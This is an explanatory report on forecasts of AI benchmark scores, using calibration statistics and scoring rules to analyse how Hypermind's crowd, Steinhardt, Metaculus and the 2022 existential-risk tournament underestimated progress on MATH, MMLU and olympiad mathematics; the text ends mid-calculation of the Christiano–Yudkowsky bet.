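# Do forecasts of AI benchmark scores leave too little room for fast progress?

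## What does it mean for an AI result to exceed a forecast's upper range?

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Forecasters try to predict the best score one or more years ahead, partly because some benchmarks track abilities that would be dangerous without further protection. A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a single number. Several times, the actual score has landed near the top of that range or above it. One of these cases, a 2021 forecast for the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH, made people ask whether forecasters leave too little room for fast progress. One such result is weak evidence that they do, but a run of them can be strong evidence, depending on where the other results fell and whether the misses had separate causes.

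### What forecasters try to predict

MMLU, a typical benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly it stopped being useful. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and people directed and checked it.) OpenAI's GPT-3, then a leading language model, scored about 43% when the benchmark appeared in 2020, against about 90% for human experts. By 2023 its successor, GPT-4, had reached 86.4%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test was hardly any use for comparing them, a problem known as saturation.

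Most forecasting questions concern the state-of-the-art score, which is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date. As long as the task set stays fixed, this score can't fall, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. It can still end up below a forecast if it rises less than the forecaster expected.

The highest score among many systems is also easy to underestimate. Suppose five developers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of passing 60% by the date in question. The chance that at least one of them does, raising the record above 60%, is 41%. A forecaster who considers only how well one typical good system will do can therefore underestimate the record.

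A score also measures ability only indirectly. Sarma and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Because the forecasting question resolves on the published score, a score inflated in this way could exceed the forecast's upper range even if the underlying ability had risen much less.

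### How forecasters state a range

A complete forecast is a probability distribution over possible scores, which forecasters usually write down as a few quantiles. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the median. She gives it a one in ten chance of exceeding the 90th percentile and a one in twenty chance of exceeding the 95th, both of which are upper quantiles. An interval runs from a lower quantile to an upper one. The 80% interval covers the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the 90% interval covers the 5th to the 95th. The top of a 90% interval is therefore the 95th percentile, which is often confused with the 90th even though a result should exceed it only half as often.

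In a forecasting tournament, the organisers publish a question that names the benchmark, the date and the systems that count. Participants enter quantiles or shape a curve. The organisers then usually pool the forecasts, for instance by taking the median of participants' answers for each quantile. After the date, they score each participant's forecast against the result.

How they score matters, because a careless rule can pay people to misreport. The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a rule under which no other forecast has a better expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, than the one she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. They also give a version for intervals. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u*, and in convenient units, it comes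 to this:

penalty = (*u* − *l*) + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

To minimize her expected penalty, a forecaster should set the upper end of her interval at her own 90th percentile. Raising that end by one point adds one point to the penalty for the extra width, but removes ten points if the result is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as she thinks the chance of a higher result is more than one in ten. For example, an interval from 20% to 60% has a penalty of 40 points if the result falls inside it and 140 if the result is 70%, while an interval from 20% to 75% has a penalty of 55 points in either case. By the same reasoning, she should set the lower end at her 10th percentile.

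The argument assumes that a forecaster cares only about her average score. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) points out that proper scoring rules for quantiles may not draw out the true quantiles from forecasters who dislike risk. Even an honest range can be bad. A proper rule gives some confidence that a range that turned out too low was what the forecaster really thought.

### From a range to a track record

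Statisticians compare results across benchmarks using the outcome percentile, which is the percentage of the forecaster's distribution that lies at or below the actual result. A result at the forecaster's median has an outcome percentile of 50. The technical name for this measure is the probability integral transform, written F(y), where F is the forecaster's cumulative distribution and y is the result.

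An exceedance is a result above a stated upper quantile of the forecast. For example, a result exceeds the 90th percentile when its outcome percentile is above 90. Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the result. For 80% intervals, coverage is the share of outcome percentiles between 10 and 90, and it should be about 80%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) applies this condition to every quantile, so results should fall below her 10th percentile about 10% of the time, below her 60th about 60% of the time, and so on. Over many forecasts, the percentiles where results land should therefore spread evenly from 0 to 100.

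Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecast, since anyone can avoid exceedances by drawing very wide ranges. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts by several imaginary forecasters. One used the current state of the weather, while another ignored it and issued the same long-run average distribution every time. Both had 90% intervals that covered the result about 90% of the time, but the second forecaster's intervals were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the first. The paper recommends aiming for the narrowest ranges that are still calibrated. Widening the ranges of AI forecasts would reduce exceedances, but it would also make the forecasts less informative.

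### One result above the range

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a median of 40% and a 90th percentile of 60% for next year's record benchmark score, and the record turns out to be 70%.

This result is an exceedance because its percentile in the forecast is above 90. How far above depends on the shape of the forecaster's upper tail, which two quantiles don't determine. A bell curve through both quantiles has a standard deviation of 15.6 points and puts 70% at about the 97th percentile. Another forecaster with the same two quantiles but a longer tail might have set her 95th percentile at 72%, which would put the same result below the 95th percentile.

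A result above 60% refutes only a forecaster who had called such a result impossible. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see results above her 90th percentile one time in ten, and over ten independent questions she has a 65% chance of seeing at least one such result. A critic who looks for a miss will therefore usually find one, even in a good forecaster's record.

A single exceedance is still some evidence that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in four chance that results pass this forecaster's 90th percentiles four times in ten, rather than one in ten, and a three in four chance that she is well calibrated. An exceedance is four times as likely if she is badly calibrated, so after seeing one, the reader should raise the probability that she is from one in four to four in seven. That is a substantial change, but it leaves the two possibilities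 almost equally likely. Repeated exceedances are much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see five or more in ten independent questions only about once in 600 such sets.

We also can't tell from one miss whether the forecaster's median was too low or her range was too narrow. She would have covered the result if she had moved her whole distribution up by 15 points, which would have put her 90th percentile at 75%. She could also have covered it by keeping the median at 40% and increasing the standard deviation from 15.6 points to 25, which would have put her 90th percentile at 72%.

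### Too low, or too narrow

Those two repairs address different faults. Directional bias means that forecasts tend to fall on one side of the results, in this case by predicting too little progress. Overprecision means that the stated ranges are too narrow, so results fall outside them too often on both sides. Telling the two faults apart requires a set of outcome percentiles. The following sets of ten percentiles are invented.

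| Forecaster | Ten outcome percentiles | Above 90 | Below 10 | Inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 6, 13, 27, 35, 48, 52, 69, 74, 88, 93 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Directional bias | 47, 66, 78, 87, 91, 93, 95, 97, 98, 99 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Overprecision | 1, 4, 8, 22, 39, 57, 76, 94, 97, 99 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Directional bias makes results cluster at the high end of the forecasts, while overprecision makes them cluster at both ends. In both cases, only four of the ten intervals contain the result, when eight should, so a study that reports coverage alone cannot distinguish the two. Counting only the results above the upper range isn't enough either, because overprecision also produces too many of those, three instead of one. A study also has to count the results below the lower range, which only overprecision makes more common than expected.

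If forecast ranges are centered correctly but too narrow, each miss is as likely to fall below the range as above it. The chance that six misses would all fall above their ranges is then one in 64. For three misses, the chance is one in eight, which is unremarkable, and much of the evidence on AI forecasts comes in sets about that small.

With longer records, statisticians plot the outcome percentiles as a histogram. In the customary reading, given by Gneiting and colleagues, a triangle indicates bias, a U shape often indicates ranges that are too narrow, and a hump in the middle indicates ranges that are too wide. A forecaster whose ranges are both too low and too narrow would have a tall pile at the highest percentiles and a smaller one at the lowest.

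The usual reading can mislead when someone pools different kinds of forecasts. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. In his example, which Gneiting and colleagues work through, a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always aims too high, another aims too low by the same amount, and the third aims correctly but gives too wide a range. All three forecast poorly, but their pooled outcome percentiles are so nearly even that the cumulative share is never off by more than about a third of a percentage point. The same could happen with AI benchmarks. Forecasts that are too low for mathematics and too high for another subject could look well calibrated when pooled or, if the errors are large, could produce a U shape that could be mistaken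 for overprecision. Sorting the forecasts by subject first is safer.

Shared causes are a bigger worry for AI than for most fields. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that errors in forecasts made on the same date may be correlated, which can violate a formal test's assumptions. One new training method can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same year. Ten results above the upper range that year might then provide little more evidence than one, and the odds of one in 600 and one in 64 above, which assume independent questions, would greatly overstate the evidence against the forecaster.

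### Why the upper end matters most

When a forecast is used to judge whether protections will be ready in time, underestimating progress is worse than overestimating it. For many other uses, the two errors are equally bad.

In the invented forecast, with its median of 40% and 90th percentile of 60%, the bell curve gives about a 5% chance that a system will score at least 65% within the year. Even if such a system would be unsafe without protections that take a year to build, a company might reasonably accept that risk and wait. But if the whole forecast should have been 15 points higher, the true chance is 26%. If the median was right and only the spread was too small, as in the stretched version above, it is 16%. In either case, the risk is roughly three to five times what the company thinks it has accepted. A result far below the forecast would only have meant that the protections were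 ready before they were needed.

Sarma and colleagues judge that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building the means to evaluate systems too soon, and they want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also acknowledge the objections that premature rules can favour large firms over small ones, that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. The last objection is a good one, and it applies to anyone who plans by an upper quantile. An upper end that is too low leaves people unprotected, but if someone inflates it to be safe, it would call for full protections all the time and planners would soon ignore it.

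## How far off were the first forecasts of competition-mathematics scores?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. Its first four benchmark questions resolved on 30 June 2022, and two results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The worse miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group helped to create. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. Steinhardt and several forecasters later wrote about what went wrong, so we can check how much of the miss came from the forecasters' beliefs and how much from the way the contest collected their answers.

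### The contest

Steinhardt's group asked for forecasts of the state-of-the-art score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH and MMLU tested language models. Something Something v2 tested whether a system could recognise what happens in a video. An adversarial version of the image set CIFAR-10 tested how well a system classifies pictures altered to fool it. Two other questions were about computing power.

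MATH requires a system to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. A problem might ask how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 7 (the answer is 28). Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported in 2023 that the computer-science undergraduates who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%. The best model at the benchmark's release in early 2021 scored about 7%. MATH's creators found that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that substantial progress would need new algorithms as well as size. A forecaster who trusted them had good reason to predict low scores. One forecaster who had relied on the benchmark's reputation looked through the problems after the first results came in and found that many were routine exercises, some easy enough for ordinary algebra software.

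MMLU draws on practice material for university and professional exams. A question might describe a patient's symptoms and ask which of four diagnoses fits. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

The forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to a proper scoring rule. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but anyone could sign up, and nobody has published a breakdown of their earlier records. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that averaged about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 per yearly question. The first year paid less, because the organisers held back most of the money for later rounds. They set aside $3,000 for all six questions in 2022, or about $8 per participant per question if they divided it evenly.

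The crowd's central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress before he saw them, and wrote that his own range for 2025 might not have reached 50%. He decided that the forecasters were probably right and that he was wrong.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Position in the forecast |
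|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Upper part, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Lower part, inside the interval |

The MATH and MMLU results were therefore above the 95th percentile of the forecasts. The MATH result was well above it, since the forecasters had thought even a score over 20% extremely unlikely. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss two or more of the results only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU were not fully independent, because both depended on the same advances in language models.

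The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google built by training PaLM, its large general-purpose language model, further on mathematical text from scientific papers and web pages. Minerva wrote out its working step by step. It attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, a method known as majority voting.

Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, apparently by coincidence. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the record before Minerva at 7%. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. A yearly score can therefore depend as much on a publication date as on the pace of research. But a day's delay would only have moved the forecasters' error to the next year, for which they had forecast 21%.

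The two vision results were unremarkable. The robustness benchmark was the only one to fall short of its forecast, and Steinhardt worried that this might mean safety properties were improving more slowly than capabilities. The result was less than four points below the forecast and inside its interval, so it is weak evidence for that concern.

### Did the contest cause the misses?

The most plausible excuse is that Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation a forecaster could enter, with a cap that varied by question. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has topped the leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER, objected in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He said that the limits made his ranges and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been, and that he wanted longer tails on all his forecasts. A result outside a 90% interval is much weaker evidence of a forecaster's overconfidence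 if the software forced them to enter a narrower interval than they believed.

After the results, however, Lifland didn't blame the cap for his miss on MATH. He hadn't used all the width that Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as the forecasting platform Metaculus allows, but he still thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. In his 2021 notes on MMLU, he asked why the maximum was so low, and after the results he saw a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU score inside his 90% interval. The cap may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss but very little of the MATH one. It also limited only the width of a forecast. Forecasters could put the middle wherever they liked, and on MATH the crowd put it 38 points too low.

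Low pay is a harder explanation to rule out from the contest alone, since few people will research a question carefully for $8 or $20. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026. Their software let them enter a distribution of any shape. Google's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had seen only about a one in four chance of a higher score by 2026.

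This wasn't strictly an exceedance, because Samotsvety gave no forecast for 2022 and 50.3% wasn't above the 90th percentile even of its forecast for 2026. But the record can't fall, so a coherent forecast for 2022 can't be higher than the one for 2026. The result would therefore have been at the 75th percentile or higher of a 2022 forecast, and presumably much higher. Lifland was also on Samotsvety's competition team, so its forecast may not be fully independent of his own.

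Steinhardt later conceded that Hypermind's forecasters seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough. Lifland predicted even slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU, but still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round. As he notes in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, that was slightly above average despite two bad misses, which means that most of the other forecasters had missed too.

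Steinhardt first thought that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He based this on his own surprise at the 2021 forecasts and on conversations in which colleagues seemed to expect less progress than he did. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. None of these researchers had recorded a forecast, and a year later Steinhardt took back much of his claim. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he suggests that experts forecast better when they write down probabilities than when they talk casually.

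Forecasters in 2021 had very few results on MATH to go on, mainly from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither model had used the step-by-step methods that later helped Minerva. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on the test, so the low scores were weak evidence that it was hard. There were also precedents for fast progress. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland mentions SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed the human score in about a year and a half. He says he gave such cases too little weight and underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had made language models popular. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, thought that even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so in hindsight. The precedents were good reason to give high scores more probability,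 but much weaker reason to put the median forecast anywhere near 50%.

### The second round

Steinhardt then entered the contest's second round himself. In July 2022 he and his group spent an hour forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023, and he published the forecasts and his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The Metaculus crowd also forecast both scores. On 30 June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, from OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, from GPT-4.

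Steinhardt's forecasts did well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and slightly underestimated the MMLU score. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranks the Metaculus crowd a little above himself, the AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament below both, and Hypermind last.

Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably close on MATH. Their median in mid-July 2022 was 64.1%, and the result fell inside their range. On MMLU their median was 72.5%, almost 14 points too low, and the result was again far outside the range. They had less excuse this time. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects among MMLU's 57. It scored about 75% on those, against 54.9% for Chinchilla. Taking the better model for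 each group of subjects gives:

67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Together, two existing systems could thus already beat Hypermind's median forecast for the following year. Someone still had to build one model with both systems' strengths, which Steinhardt thought was 65% likely. He published this argument, and said the Hypermind median was too low, four weeks before Hypermind's forecasts closed.

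One participant in the contest suggested some reasons for the poor result. Hypermind's traders seemed to him less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and the site displayed the current record beside each question, which may have kept careless forecasts close to it. He also wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the year before. He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. The people with the best information about a coming record may be unable to share it, so crowd forecasts have to allow for results that a few insiders have already seen.

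The Metaculus crowd, by contrast, ended up slightly overestimating the MATH result. In July 2022 its median was 74%. Later forecasts on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* have a median of 76.3%, and the middle half runs from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the result of 69.6% fell just below that range. For MMLU, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a median of 86.6%, almost exactly the result. The middle half of those forecasts is only 2.3 points wide, so they probably date from after GPT-4's release and shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

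Two good results can't establish that Steinhardt or Metaculus was well calibrated, and Steinhardt warns about the small number. He was also the judge if the MATH result was in doubt, which he called a bit sketchy. Still, the second round makes it harder to argue that these benchmarks were simply unpredictable. After seeing Minerva's score, some forecasters got both questions about right, while Hypermind's crowd again missed badly on MMLU.

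### Where the extra points came from

Steinhardt used several methods to forecast the record score on MATH. The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, however, progress had usually slowed after the first big jump. He guessed that progress on MATH would continue at about 60% of its earlier speed, which gave an estimate of 71% for the same date.

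He also estimated the chance of a year without significant progress. By his count, six papers since the start of 2019 had introduced a language model that set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is 18%. For major papers on mathematics, he assumed 1.1 a year and got a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but quiet years in the two fields probably coincide, and a new language model might never be tested on MATH, so he settled on 12%.

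Finally, he listed the improvements researchers could still make to Minerva and estimated the gain from each. A year later he went back to the list and guessed what had produced the actual gain.

| Source of improvement | Expected gain in points, July 2022 | His estimate of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority voting | 8, possibly up to 25 | None that counted |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
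| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| Training a model on enough data for its size | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |
| Total | 14 easy to imagine | 18 |

(The record actually rose by 19.3 points, so his estimates leave about one point over.)

The expected total is lower than the sum of the individual gains because Steinhardt assumed only some of these improvements would happen. He thought a gain of 21 points was fairly plausible and didn't rule out 28.

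The largest item in the right-hand column came about almost by accident. OpenAI's researchers meant only to teach GPT-4 to put each step of a solution on its own line, so that they could check the steps separately. They had it solve practice problems, then trained it on the solutions that reached the correct answer. Other researchers had used a similar technique to raise scores on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, from 74% to 82%, and Steinhardt suspects that it helped here too. He had expected better step-by-step working to come more from how people prompted a model than from how they trained it.

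He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's model was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialised mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the test.

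The right-hand column is guesswork, since OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4. If those guesses are roughly correct, Steinhardt's total was good even though several of his individual estimates were not. The improvement he expected to help most added nothing to the official score, but others made up for it. When several ideas might work, a forecaster can have reason to expect progress without knowing which will, even if each one looks doubtful.

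### Which scores counted

OpenAI's researchers improved on majority voting by training a second model to check solutions and pick the best one, which raised the score by about ten points. Steinhardt excluded that result because the training used data that the question's rules didn't allow. Without this rule, the record would have been close to 80%, and the forecast would have been slightly too low instead of slightly too high.

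There was a similar dispute over whether to count scores from models that used tools. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. One commenter argued that this shouldn't count, because many of the problems come from contests that ban calculators and the human scores had been collected without them. Some of the contest answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can try every possibility, and the test then measures the ability to write a short script. Others replied that a benchmark meant to track real capabilities should include tools, because they are part of what an AI system can do.

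The rules on calculators were inconsistent. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus forecasters about a later date, and a comment there in early 2022 ruled calculators out. The text of the question for June 2023 didn't mention them. Steinhardt seems to have assumed that they were allowed, because he gave a 50% chance that someone would add one if an industry lab published a paper on mathematics that year. The 84.3% score came too late to affect the 2023 result, but it was almost 15 points above the official record. Anyone using such a forecast to plan for dangerous capabilities would want the higher figure, because people who misuse an AI system would let it use a calculator.

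### The 2021 forecast to its end

The original forecast for MATH ran to June 2025, and the record stayed far above it throughout.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | About 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | About 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | About 52% | About 95% or higher |

The figure for June 2024 is a minimum, since the record can't have fallen after 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported a score of about 95%. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

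By then many developers had stopped reporting scores on the whole benchmark and were using MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The best models reached at least 97.3% on it in 2025. A score on the subset isn't strictly a score on MATH, and the 94.8% may also have come from the subset. The change of test makes little difference to the size of the miss. If the 500 problems are a fair sample, a score of 97.3% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, while the gap between forecast and result is more than 40 points. The subset would have to be drastically easier than the full set to explain that gap. Metaculus closed its own question about June 2025 on 29 June that year and afterwards listed it as waiting to be resolved.

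The crowd's forecast range for June 2025 was about 40% to 60%, though Hypermind's cap may have made it too narrow. The record score passed the top of that range two years early. In 2021 Steinhardt extended the crowd's curve and found it consistent with 80% by about 2028, a prospect he called wild. OpenAI passed 80% four years sooner than that.

These four misses are not independent evidence against the forecasters, because once Minerva had scored 50.3%, the forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were certain to be too low. Only the forecast for 2025 was still above Minerva's score, by less than two points, and the score of 69.6% in June 2023 exceeded it.

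## How did superforecasters and AI experts do in the 2022 tournament?

Hypermind's contest paid its forecasters very little and had no separate group of AI researchers, so its misses may not reflect what careful forecasters could have done. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is a better test. It covered some of the same benchmarks, and its participants worked on their forecasts for months. They included AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Like Hypermind's forecasters, both groups expected too little AI progress. The evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated is fairly strong, but the experts' results aren't far from what a well-calibrated group might get.

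### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. It also asked questions that could be answered within a few years, partly to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately held different views about the distant future.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and the organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Participants could revise their own forecasts after each round of argument. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

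The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments. For forecasts about years after 2030, they couldn't wait for the results, so they used reciprocal scoring. As Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute, this rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. That is a questionable incentive for anyone with unusual views about AI, but it didn't apply to the benchmark forecasts for 2024, which the institute could compare with actual scores.

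Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and they weren't a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). Those who stayed may have expected faster progress than their colleagues did, so their results can't show how well AI researchers in general would have done.

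### The AI results

In September 2025 the institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities below for three benchmarks and for an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

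| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts | Outcome percentile, superforecasters | Outcome percentile, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 92.8 | 75 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 79.9 | 56.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 97.7 | 91.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 90.3 | 75.4 |

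The last two columns are based on the assumption that each probability is the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. This is straightforward for the olympiad, because participants forecast the year of the first gold medal. It is less clear for the benchmarks, because the institute describes those figures only as the probabilities assigned to "the achieved outcomes". The chance of an equal or higher score is a much more natural reading than the chance of that exact score or of a band of scores around it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that participants gave numerical forecasts as five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, and such a forecast gives almost no probability to any exact score. A band is possible in principle, but it would have to be very wide to hold 43.5% of the experts' forecast for QuALITY.

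For a rough check, Steinhardt's 2023 comparison of the forecasts gives the AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 as a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A bell curve through those two points gives a 21.4% chance of a score above about 87%, which is a plausible record for some point in 2024. But Barnett's question about the record on 1 January 2025 resolved at 94.8%, and the same curve gives only about a 5% chance of a score that high. The institute may have used an earlier date or different rules about which systems counted. It may also have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, which can make a group's upper tail fatter.

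This choice affects how bad the forecasts look. A result of 94.8% would be almost exactly at the experts' 95th percentile instead of their 79th, and above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

### How surprising were these results?

According to the institute's figures, three of the four results were above the superforecasters' 90th percentile, but only the olympiad gold was above their 95th. The olympiad gold was also above the experts' 90th percentile, and no result was above their 95th.

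If the superforecasters were well calibrated and the questions were independent, three or more of the four results would pass the 90th percentile only about one time in 270. But the MATH result passed it by less than a point. With a slightly lower MATH score, the count would have been two, and a calibrated group would see two or more about one time in 19. It's safer to use the percentiles of all four results than to count how many pass the 90th.

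If a group is calibrated, its average probability in the table should usually be near 50%. Across sets of four independent questions, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or lower about once in 1,050 sets, and 24.6% or lower about once in 25.

But these questions weren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on all of them, and two were about mathematics. If the four results count as only two independent ones, the odds become about one in 53 for the superforecasters and one in eight for the experts. If they count as only one, the odds are about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters' forecasts therefore look too low unless nearly all the surprise had a single cause. The experts' forecasts may also have been too low, but these four results are weak evidence of it.

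At least one forecast outside the table was also too low. In its 2023 summary, the Forecasting Research Institute judged the forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2024 already wrong. The highest cost so far can't fall, so that forecast must have been too low. The institute scored other measures of AI progress too, so the four in the table could be the worst misses.

Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) point out in *Language models surprised us* that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts worse if Cotra was right. The superforecasters raised theirs a little.

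### What changed after Minerva

The probabilities in the table come from the end of the tournament, after both groups had months to learn about Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters' first forecasts were far lower. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score, which Google published around the time they made those forecasts.

The record reached 69.6% in June 2023, so the first forecast would have been far too low with a year still to go. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. The experts may have understood the field better, or they may just have heard about Minerva sooner, since the typical first-stage forecast dates from about July 2022.

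By October the superforecasters had raised their range a lot. One participant cited Steinhardt's report on the first Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd still thought the new range looked low. It gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances it gave of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. According to the institute's figures, neither score exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

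The superforecasters deserve some credit for changing their minds. But a planner using their first upper range would have learned within weeks that it was too low to be useful, and only because Google published a paper. Their final range was still a little low, even though they had just seen the MATH record rise by more than 40 points.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

The superforecasters' worst miss was the olympiad. In February 2022, before the tournament, Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who had once competed in the olympiad, gave a similar event a probability of 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected progress to be less predictable, gave it at least 16%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out both forecasts and how much each man should gain from being right.

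Neither number came from much research. Yudkowsky had seen a Metaculus forecast of 8% and doubled it. Christiano started at 4% and doubled his forecast within a week, without any new evidence about AI, after looking through ten past contests. He found that a contestant could often win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He could imagine a machine winning gold at two of the ten contests, and thought gold at four others would be difficult but possible.

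They measured the stakes in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. With Yudkowsky's forecast taken as exactly 16%, the two possible outcomes were:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

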